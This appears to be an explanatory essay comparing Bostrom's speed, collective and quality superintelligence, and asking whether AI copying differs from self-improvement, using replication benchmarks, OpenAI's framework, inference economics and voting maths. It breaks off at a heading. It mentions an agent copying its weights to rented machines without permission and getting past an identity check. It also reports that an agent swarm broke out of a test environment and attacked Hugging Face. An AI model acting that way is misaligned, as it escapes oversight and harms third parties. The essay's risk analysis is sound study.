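# Collective, speed and quality superintelligence, and the difference between many AI copies and smarter AI

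## The three forms of superintelligence and the claim that they separate copying from self-improvement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" much of its present meaning in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

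In the third chapter of the book, Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. In his terms, a speed superintelligence outthinks people because it thinks faster, a collective superintelligence because it consists of a great many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence because it thinks better.

Since then, AI companies and safety researchers have come to worry that an AI system might start more copies of itself, perhaps on computers its developer doesn't control, or make itself or its successor more capable. Copying seems to match Bostrom's collective form because it increases the number of systems, and self-improvement seems to match his quality form because it improves their thinking. Whether these matches hold depends a good deal on how each term is defined.

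### Models, weights and copies

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes how developers currently set the weights. They train a large network to predict human-made data, then fine-tune it in several stages. After that the weights are frozen, so ordinary use doesn't change them.

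A user talks to a copy of the model, or an instance, which is one running process that loads the weights and applies them to its own prompt, context and task. A popular model runs as many copies at once. They all use the same weights, and none can access what the others are working on unless somebody connects them.

A model's skill sits in its weights and code, which a computer can duplicate exactly. Human skill can't be copied this way. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first has to train one for years, because nobody can read the first surgeon's skill out of her brain. If θ is the model's weights and c is everything in a copy's context, the model computes a probability p(y | c, θ) for each possible next piece of output y. Two copies with the same θ and c compute the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. Their answers can still differ,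 because the software normally draws from those probabilities at random, and once their contexts differ, their later answers can diverge widely. But the formula has no term for how many other copies exist.

Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy a program's memory state as well as its code, and they compare the memory state to a creature's lifetime experience and the code to its DNA. Copying only the weights produces an agent that starts fresh, while copying the context as well produces a fork, a second agent that continues the first one's job from the same point with everything the first had picked up. An operator can also halt a copy, store it, and resume it later on a different machine.

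Bostrom had already counted duplication among the advantages of digital minds. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to his third chapter, lists it alongside easy editing and, for some forms of AI, shared memories. The guide says that some of these advantages would be transformative on their own, and asks readers to imagine a world in which people could be replicated cheaply and perfectly with their skills intact.

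Each copy needs a computer to run on, so the number of copies depends on the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. They also estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy that runs now, that would be enough in principle to run more than one per living person. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, and larger future models could use up much of the gain. But even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the populations would still number in the millions.

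### Replication, adaptation and self-improvement

Replication means starting more copies of the same model without changing its weights or design, regardless of who starts them. A company replicates its model when it runs it on more servers to meet demand, and so does an agent that copies its own weights to a rented machine without permission, which is the case safety researchers mostly care about.

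Kinniment and colleagues introduced the term that shaped this discussion, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An agent with ARA can acquire resources, create copies of itself, and "adapt to novel challenges" that it meets in the wild. Grouping copying with adaptation makes sense for their purpose, since they wanted to know how close language-model agents had come to operating on their own, and such an agent would have uses for both. The term is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether copying differs from self-improvement.

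"Adaptation" is an awkward term here because an agent can adapt with or without a change to its model. Suppose an agent tries to rent a server, runs into an unfamiliar identity check, and works out how to get past it. It has adapted, but its weights haven't changed, and what it worked out is lost when the process ends unless something stores it. If the agent then trained its weights on the episode, every copy made from the new weights would start with the lesson, and the change might count as self-improvement.

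Later work on replication has tended to be narrower. *RepliBench*, a suite of tests for language-model agents, divides the capability into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping the model running there for long periods. It does not include improving the model.

An AI system self-improves when it raises its own ability or that of its later versions, and the process is recursive when each gain helps produce the next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which capabilities need safeguards, defines AI self-improvement as a system's ability "to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability". In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer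 as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", once AI research is fully automated. One sign of that would be advancing a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Some of this acceleration has already happened. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published details of how AI speeds up the company's research.

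Genewein and colleagues define self-improvement more broadly. They use "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that AI contributes to AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI contributes more. They name three mechanisms after stages in human evolution. In the "genetic" mechanism, AI systems produce better code, training methods or chip designs for their successors. In the "memetic" mechanism, they produce reusable material such as proofs, software tools and notes, which later systems look up or train on. The example given is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. In the "cooperative" mechanism, specialised agents divide the labour and do the same work with fewer resources. The group uses the saved resources to add agents and specialise further, and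 the gains compound.

A group of AIs could in principle make some progress through cooperation without changing any weights. If this counts as self-improvement, its definition already includes part of collective superintelligence. OpenAI's definition focuses on research, so it separates the two more clearly.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a particular human brain, on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of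 intellectual work in one working day, which is roughly right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over nine hundred years. Only the pace of the person's thinking has improved, so she may still be unable to follow a proof that she couldn't follow before, even with centuries to study it.

A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". It is judged by how well the whole group solves problems. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how AI researchers think about general intelligence, quotes Bostrom's phrase for this, "collective intellectual problem-solving capacity". Companies, governments and academic fields all pool many minds, but they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence must far outperform.

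One example of collective superintelligence would be a research field with a thousand times as many scientists and institutions good enough to let them use one another's results. In an earlier short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power probably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops, and discussed more people and better institutions as ways to raise what humanity can solve jointly. The book keeps both approaches. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a collective improves when it gains members or when somebody organises them better, and it does best on work that splits into parts that can run in parallel. Copying a model adds members, but somebody else still has to organise them.

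Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three forms to define. Bostrom describes a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", which leaves "qualitatively" unexplained. He clarifies it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, and the gap between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it. A troop of chimpanzees doesn't work out algebra when it is given more members or more time. A quality superintelligence would surpass us roughly as we surpass chimpanzees, and in practice we couldn't do some of what it did, however many of us tried.

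*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It then questions whether the collective form belongs on the list, because being many looks more like a means of becoming faster or better than a separate way of being intelligent. Bostrom argues that the forms differ in what each can do directly, but that any of them could eventually build the others.

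### The argument in four premises

The argument that these forms separate copying from self-improvement is a reconstruction, put together from claims that different people make for different reasons. Genewein and colleagues come closest to stating it. They write that running more instances of the same system wouldn't raise the intelligence of an individual model, though it might be enough to staff large organisations of digital workers that are collectively much more capable. They also treat groups of agents and recursive improvement as distinct pathways to superintelligence. But they are mapping routes and obstacles, and they stress that progress on one pathway can boost the others. For the practical step, that evaluators should handle the two separately, the best source is OpenAI. Put together, the argument runs:

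1. Replication leaves each copy's ability unchanged.
2. What a population gains from numbers is therefore collective only.
3. Self-improvement raises quality.
4. Numbers and quality need different resources and pose different dangers, so evaluators should assess the two apart.

The claim that replication leaves ability unchanged rests on the formula above, which doesn't include the number of copies. A researcher could test the claim by recording one copy's score on a fixed set of tasks, with fixed prompts and tools, then starting ten thousand more copies and retesting the first under the same conditions. If the new copies cause its score to change, the claim is false.

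The score could rise if the tested copy can read notes that the other copies have left. A defender would reply that the copy's context has changed, so the gain comes from shared learning rather than copying, and a critic would have to show that the two can't be separated in practice. The score could also fall. An agent that finds only small machines to spread to might store each weight with fewer digits to make the model fit, and the resulting copies might be slightly less capable than the original. The definition doesn't count this as replication because the weights have changed, so the premise still holds, but only by excluding some realistic ways of spreading.

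The step from there to "collective only" depends on an unstated assumption that a group of unimproved members can't itself be better in kind. Identical members don't guarantee this, because a group also has a structure, which includes who checks whose work, who sees what, and how the task is divided. A clear counterexample would be a type of problem that one copy never solves, however long it runs, but that a thousand copies of the same model solve reliably.

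Genewein and colleagues think that groups of specialised agents might show abilities well beyond the sum of their members, but they are much less sure about groups of identical agents. They observe that human organisations seem to gain both from working in parallel and from having members who differ. How far giving copies different prompts can make up for their lack of variety is an open research question.

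A simpler objection to "only" is that copying can shorten the time a task takes. A search that takes one copy a thousand hours, about six weeks, might take a thousand copies one hour plus the time to combine their results. To an outside observer, the group is faster. A defender can answer that no copy thinks any faster and that collectives are good at finishing divisible work quickly. That answer holds as long as "faster" refers to the individual copies, but Bostrom's definitions are about systems.

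The premise that self-improvement raises quality would fail if AI research by AI mainly produced cheaper or faster AI of the same quality, which is plausible. Algorithmic efficiency is the standard measure of how little computing a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that it improves three- to sixfold a year in training. They also cite AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that has found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips. The immediate gain from such discoveries is the same thinking for less money, and the developer can spend the savings on more copies, on faster ones, or on training a better model.

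Evidence for this premise would have to show that a single copy of a later model can succeed where its predecessor couldn't, with no more time or computing than the predecessor had. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold includes something close to this, using the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example. Its "High" threshold measures how much help researchers get, so a model could cross it before anyone had trained a better successor.

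The last premise joins two factual claims to a recommendation. The two risks do seem to depend on different resources. An agent that wants to spread has to find money, machines and a way to keep running. A large group also needs energy and coordination, which gets harder as the group grows. For recursive improvement, Genewein and colleagues expect the obstacles to be slow experiments, expensive training runs, diminishing returns, and above all evaluation, because a system that keeps optimising against a test will sooner or later exhaust the test or find its flaws, and nobody yet knows how to produce trustworthy tests fast enough. However, both risks depend on computing power. If it proved to be the one input that limits everything, an overseer could learn most of what matters about both risks by measuring how much computing power a system controls, and the case for assessing them separately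 would be weaker.

OpenAI's framework is the strongest evidence that copying and self-improvement pose different dangers, because the company originally grouped them in one category, Model Autonomy, and split it in April 2025. The three resulting categories are self-improvement, autonomous replication and adaptation, and acting for long periods without human direction. OpenAI said it made self-improvement a separate category because self-improvement poses a distinct risk, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, and requires different tests from the other two.

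The consequences differ too. If a model reaches "Critical" in self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI put replication in a list of research categories, where its main commitment is to study the threat further. Part of the reason is that, in 2025, OpenAI considered its account of how replication leads to severe harm less mature. Further research could change that assessment without making the two dangers any more or less alike.

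*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), also separates copying from self-improvement. It treats autonomous replication as a dangerous capability and self-improvement as a source of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. This is weaker support, because a textbook has to put each topic somewhere, and Grey and Segerie warn that their categories overlap.

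A tight link between copying and self-improvement would refute the claim about dangers. If nearly every system that could do one could also do the other, separate tests would mostly duplicate each other. And if large populations of copies reliably went on to produce better models, a test of replication would also be an early test of self-improvement. OpenAI has had to deal with both concerns within weeks. The Fortune article that described AI speeding up the company's research also recounted how a swarm of its agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither event proves that the other was coming.

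Speed has no obvious place in this argument. Replication doesn't make a copy think faster. Self-improvement might, but the argument links it to quality instead. An operator can also get the same answers in a tenth of the time by moving an unchanged model to better chips. In Bostrom's scheme this is a step towards superintelligence, but under the definitions above it is neither replication nor self-improvement, because it creates no new copies or weights. His definition of quality superintelligence sets only a minimum speed, that of a human mind.

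Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose to prevent speed superintelligence separately, by capping an AI's hardware, for instance its operations per second. They warn that a system held to human pace could still be superintelligent in quality. Their proposal also assumes separate software limits that keep the AI from buying more computing power online. Extra computing power can run more copies or run the existing ones faster, and the four premises cover only the extra copies. An overseer who tracked only the number of copies and the quality of the model would see no change if every copy began to work ten times as fast.

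## Speed: faster thinking, which neither copying nor better thinking captures

A system's speed is the number of serial steps it completes per unit of time. A step is serial if it can't start until the one before it has finished. Throughput is the total number of steps completed per unit of time, whether or not they depend on one another. Ten copies of a model running side by side have ten times the throughput of one copy but the same speed.

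Speed and throughput are both easy to measure in language models. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. Tokens per second for one copy therefore measures speed, and tokens per second for the whole data centre measures throughput. These figures can only be compared within one model, because another model may need half as many tokens for the same job.

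In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls the resource that speed provides "serial causal depth". His example is that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Brains have very little serial depth. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred serial steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴ steps one after another in a day. By comparison, a nonstop conversation with one remark every five seconds would reach only about 10¹² remarks in 150,000 years, although a processor's step is much simpler than a remark.

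### What a faster copy costs

A fixed amount of computing power can be used to run more copies, run faster copies, or let each copy think for longer. In the ideal case, the total number of tokens is copies × tokens per second × seconds. Ten million tokens are enough for a thousand copies to think for 10,000 tokens each, or for a hundred to think for 100,000 each. At 50 tokens per second, the thousand copies finish in a little over three minutes and the hundred copies in about 33. Longer thinking gives each copy more serial steps, but the user has to wait for them. At 750 tokens per second, the hundred copies would finish in just over two minutes.

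AI companies already sell all of these options. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists five levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers. It also lists a Fast mode at twice the standard price per token, and Batch and Flex modes at half the standard price for work that can wait. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises up to 2.5 times the speed for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also offers up to 2.5 times the speed at double the token price, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

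On Anthropic's terms, a fast copy does a given job in 40% of the time at twice the cost. It writes 2.5 times as many tokens an hour as a standard copy, and each token costs double, so an hour of it costs as much as an hour of five standard copies, which together would write twice as much. Prices are only a rough guide to what the hardware can do, though, because they also depend on what customers will pay.

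The physical reason for the trade-off has to do with memory. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025), a researcher at the research group Epoch, explains that a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. One read can serve many copies at once, because they all use the same weights, so extra copies are cheap until the chip runs out of capacity for arithmetic. To speed up a single copy, the operator has to spread the weights over several chips so that each has less to read. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, and the exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. In a simplified form of Erdil's model, the time per token on n chips is

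a(√n − 1) + m/n

where m is the time one chip would need to read all the weights and a depends on communication delays. The second term shrinks as n grows and the first term gets bigger. Beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the copy slower, no matter how much money the operator has.

Erdil's best case for Llama 3 8B, a small model with eight billion weights, is 966 tokens per second on 11 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 would produce about 210, so eleven times the hardware gives less than five times the speed. For GPT-4, using an outside estimate of its design, the best case is 56 tokens per second on 173 chips. As a rule of thumb, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Insofar as larger models are also better, using hardware for quality leaves less of it for speed.

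Newer hardware has moved these limits. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published in August, announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. In October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), from Nvidia, reported a speedup of up to eight times for the newer and larger GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are sellers' maximums, but customers can now buy roughly a tenfold increase in speed. They can't buy a thousandfold increase at any price, though they can routinely pay for a thousand more copies.

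### When a thousand copies finish no sooner than one

How far numbers can replace speed depends on how much of a task the copies can share out. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, makes this exact. Suppose one copy finishes a task in one unit of time, and N copies can split a share f of the work evenly. The remaining 1 − f has to happen in sequence, so it takes just as long as before. The divisible part now takes f/N. The new total is (1 − f) + f/N, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

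speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 90% of a task can be divided among copies and the rest must be done in sequence, 1,000 copies speed it up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. A task that takes one copy ten hours would take a thousand copies one hour and 32 seconds. A single copy running ten times as fast would need one hour, and even a million copies would take slightly longer than that.

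The number of copies needed to match the tenfold copy is sensitive to small changes in f. At f = 0.95, 19 copies are enough, and at f = 0.99, 11 are enough. A few percentage points of serial work can therefore change the answer, and people rarely know the serial share of a research or engineering project in advance. The formula also leaves out coordination, which would slow the group further. However, it assumes a fixed task. In ten hours, a thousand copies could do a far larger job than the tenfold copy could, provided the extra work can be divided among them.

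Faster thinking doesn't shorten the part of a task spent waiting. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, a copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes it only about 1.8 times as fast. Yudkowsky says that in astronomy, faster thinkers would mostly be more frustrated about telescope time, while in theoretical mathematics, thinking speed is nearly the only limit. He suspects that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night and would stay open if their instruments were the bottleneck.

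Some evidence of this kind comes from AI research itself. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. Each round depends on the results of the last, so extra copies wouldn't have shortened the sequence in the same way. OpenAI gives no measurements, and the gain presumably depends on how much of each experiment is spent waiting for the model.

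### Can a fast system do everything a group can?

In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace argues that a fast system can do anything a comparable group of slower systems can do, at least as well. Her reasons are that a group needs a task that can be divided, usually loses more to communication, and can't finish any single piece of work as quickly.

A scheduling argument supports her. One copy that runs N times as fast as each member of a group of N can keep pace with the whole group by doing a little of each member's work in turn and saving its place each time it switches. Computers routinely share one processor among many programs this way. The group can't always match the fast copy, because N slow copies can't get through a chain of dependent steps N times as fast as one slow copy could.

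As a counterexample to her own claim, Grace notes that groups often get more productive thinking done than one person could, because their members have different knowledge and approaches. She replies that a single fast system could take different approaches at different times. This reply seems inadequate for human groups, since a sped-up surgeon who needs legal advice would first have to study law. It works much better for copies of one model, whose differences come from their prompts, their contexts and chance. An operator can get the same variety from one fast copy by running it with each prompt and context in turn, clearing the previous context each time so that earlier ideas don't influence later ones.

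She also compares speed and numbers on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people would be only a bit faster than one, depending on how much their individual performance varies. If each searcher needs about an hour whatever happens, ten searching separately also need about an hour. But if success is mostly luck, with the same small chance of finding the fact in every minute, ten independent searchers will on average finish in a tenth of the time, as one person at ten times the speed would.

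The word "comparable" limits Grace's argument in practice. One copy at a thousand times the speed would beat a thousand copies on nearly any intellectual task, but Erdil's model implies that nobody can get that speed by adding chips. Anyone who wants a thousand times more thinking per hour has to get most of it by running more copies, and accept the losses that Amdahl's law describes. A group of copies can also run on machines in many places and survive if somebody switches one of them off.

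### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did not think speed could eventually add up to quality. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more profound that he admitted he couldn't describe precisely. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

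Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out. He used the dog only to argue that more time doesn't close some gaps in ability. An imagined objector in Yudkowsky's paper makes a similar point, that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years.

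*Genius dogs* (Bostrom 1997), a half-joking mailing-list post written four years after Vinge's essay, describes how sped-up dogs could perform at genius level after all. A trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple device that can in principle carry out any computation. Coloured lights are the input and a push of the paw is the output. Somebody then uploads the dogs to an enormous computer, where they run back and forth along a virtual tape and follow the instructions on it. Because dogs get bored and make mistakes, the majority's answer counts, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape could be a general learning algorithm or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

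Bostrom's recipe is sound in principle, but the genius comes from the tape, and any other processor could replace the dogs. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people: someone who can't grasp linear algebra could, given endless time and paper, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand the subject. The dogs would also need to be absurdly fast. Yudkowsky uses a crude figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second for a human brain. If a dog carries out one instruction per second and runs a million times faster than normal, it would take over 300 years to simulate one second of the genius's thought, even if one instruction were enough for each operation. Vinge's claim still holds for a mind that runs only its own program. He allowed for the alternative in an aside about a dog's mind that somebody cleverly rewires before speeding it up. Rewiring the dog improves its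 quality, and giving it the tape in effect does the same.

The analogy carries over less clearly to minds that can build on their own results. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, and Yudkowsky thinks our abilities differ from theirs mainly because there has been time for one discovery to follow another. Those thousand years produced a great deal of new insight, but that took many people and new generations, so it doesn't show that one sped-up person would get as far. It does suggest that what speed can achieve depends on what a mind can already do. A model that can write notes, run tests and learn from the results has more to gain from a thousand years than a dog has.

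### Returns on size, speed and numbers

Yudkowsky compares what a mind gains from being larger, being faster and having company. He is least confident about size. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Brains use a lot of energy, so if extra tissue had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made additional tissue more worthwhile, though he can't say how much more.

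Yudkowsky's example of the limits of numbers is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against the World, a team of over fifty thousand people who chose their moves by vote, with five young players and masters to advise them. About five thousand people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but it lost after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, the World had roughly 10¹⁸ synapses and Kasparov had 10¹⁴. The comparison is weakened by the fact that most of the voters weren't strong players. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which he says weakens the evidence substantially. The World also couldn't duplicate its best player, as is possible with AI.

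Yudkowsky nonetheless thinks an extra decade is worth much more to science than extra scientists, and he notes that Intel didn't try to double its pace by doubling its research staff. AI copies will face the same limit if discoveries have to build on one another, but they may not if the cause is human institutions and slow communication. Yudkowsky leans towards the second explanation, though he says he knows most scientific fields only from a distance.

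Even so, he doubted in 2013 that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, because processors had barely gained serial speed since 2004, and he expected better algorithms to matter more. But he also thought that the first advanced AIs would probably waste a lot of serial time, and that better algorithms or more hardware could then make them much faster, though this might happen only once. The recent eightfold and fourteenfold gains fit that expectation fairly well. They came within months of each other, and they don't establish that anyone can repeat them.

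### Hardware or software

More or better hardware can make an AI system faster. This resembles running more copies of the system, since both require money, chips and electricity. Genewein and colleagues list faster thinking and exact copying as separate advantages of digital minds, and both grow with computing power. The operator can use the chips to speed up one copy or to run more copies.

An AI can also become faster because its software improves. If an AI makes the improvements, that is self-improvement in Genewein and colleagues' broad sense. GPT-6 Astra is a current example. Harris credits part of Ultrafast's speed to optimisations made with OpenAI's own models, and quotes OpenAI's Philippe Tillet saying that Astra can write high-performance kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip. Astra's contribution made it faster without having to improve its answers.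 Harris doesn't separate the software's share of the gain from the hardware's, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in the hardware.

An outside observer who sees only that a system has sped up can't tell whether the gain came from hardware or software. An evaluator with access could find out by running the old and new versions on the same chips. If the new version is still faster, the software has improved. The system's owner can also use the gain to run more copies instead of running each one faster.

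## Collective: what many identical copies can and cannot do

An owner with spare computing power can run more copies of an AI and have them all attempt the same problem, vote on an answer, or divide up a job. The copies don't need to learn anything to do this, and copies that don't learn are the fairest test of the premise that adding copies brings only collective gains. The premise would be false if a thousand such copies reliably solved a kind of problem that one copy never solves, however long it runs.

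### Repeated attempts

Suppose one copy has a chance p of solving a problem, and k copies try it independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy independently has a small chance p of solving a problem, it takes about 3/p copies to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. That is 300 copies if p is 1%, and three million if p is one in a million. If p is zero, no number of copies helps. The chance that at least one of k copies succeeds, averaged over a set of problems, is called the group's coverage, or pass@k.

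*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage by giving DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, 250 separate attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with a single attempt, and at least one of the 250 attempts succeeded for 56% of them. The best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

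Some very weak models gained even more. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million weights, solved 0.27% of a set of maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family solved any programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect these models had seen too little code in training.

Those failures don't prove that p was exactly zero. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce the right program. But if p is 10⁻³⁰, the group needs about 3 × 10³⁰ copies, and nobody will ever run that many. In practice, a group "can't" solve a problem when 3/p is more copies than anyone can run.

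An average p can be misleading because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves the average problem in a maths test 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most of the extra attempts go to problems it has already solved or has almost no chance of solving.

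Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out what this does to large groups. On any one problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole test, the problems with tiny values of p come to dominate what remains unsolved. If there are enough of them, coverage c follows a power law,

−log c ≈ a·k^(−b)

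where a and b depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the unsolved share. With b = 0.5, for instance, the operator has to quadruple the number of copies to halve that share, and then quadruple it again for the next halving.

Repeated attempts can still be cheaper than using a stronger model. When Brown and colleagues compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total. One attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7% for $51. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the DeepSeek system was more capable.

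None of this contradicts the premise, though. Running 300 copies side by side would only save time, because one copy that made 300 attempts in a row, starting afresh each time, would have the same 95% chance.

### Finding the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if nobody knows which one did. In the example with p = 1%, 300 copies produce on average three right answers and 297 wrong ones. The group needs a checker to identify the right ones.

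*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a formal proof that passes a proof checker is guaranteed to be correct. But programmers usually rely on unit tests, which run a program on a few sample cases, and a faulty program can pass those by luck. Making more attempts doesn't help the system tell such a program from a correct one.

Iyengar derives how much this costs. Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits a random answer from those accepted. Each attempt then yields an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). After N attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

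(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. If p is again 1% and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, the ceiling is only about 50%, because wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones. If the checker accepts 10% of the wrong answers, the ceiling falls to 9%. In both cases 300 copies practically reach the ceiling, so improving the checker would help more than adding copies.

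Without a good checker, a system can choose the most common answer or use a reward model, which scores answers. Brown and colleagues tried both with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths problems. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems that at least one attempt solved) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the system submitted a wrong answer on more than half the problems even though some copy had found the right one.

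A proof checker may add an ability that no copy has, making the copies and checker together better in kind than any single copy. That improvement would come from the checker and not from the number of copies, because one copy that worked through the attempts in turn would gain just as much from the checker.

### Voting and shared mistakes

The case for voting goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, then the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so voting can amplify mistakes just as strongly.

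Copies of one model don't err independently, since they all have the same weights. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if one copy's mistakes give no information about another's and 1 if all copies make exactly the same mistakes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the standard derivation of what this does to a vote. Let v be the variance of a single vote. The average of n votes then has variance

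v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent voters,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, a thousand copies count as about five independent voters, and so do a million, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case in which the copies all give one common answer with a fixed probability and otherwise vote independently. Suppose they give a common answer on a random fifth of the questions, and each of a thousand copies is right 60% of the time. The correlation is then 0.2, which makes the effective number about five. A majority of five independent voters with the same accuracy would be right only 68% of the time,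 but the majority of the copies is right about 92% of the time, because it is almost always right on the other four fifths of the questions.

A different kind of overlap is much worse. Suppose each copy has a 75% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 25% chance on the rest. The average accuracy is still 60%, and the correlation is about 0.22, almost the same as before. But now the majority is right on 70% of the questions and wrong on nearly all the others, however many copies vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which something common to all the voters makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. For copies of one model, these common factors would include any misconception in the weights.

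### How alike the errors are

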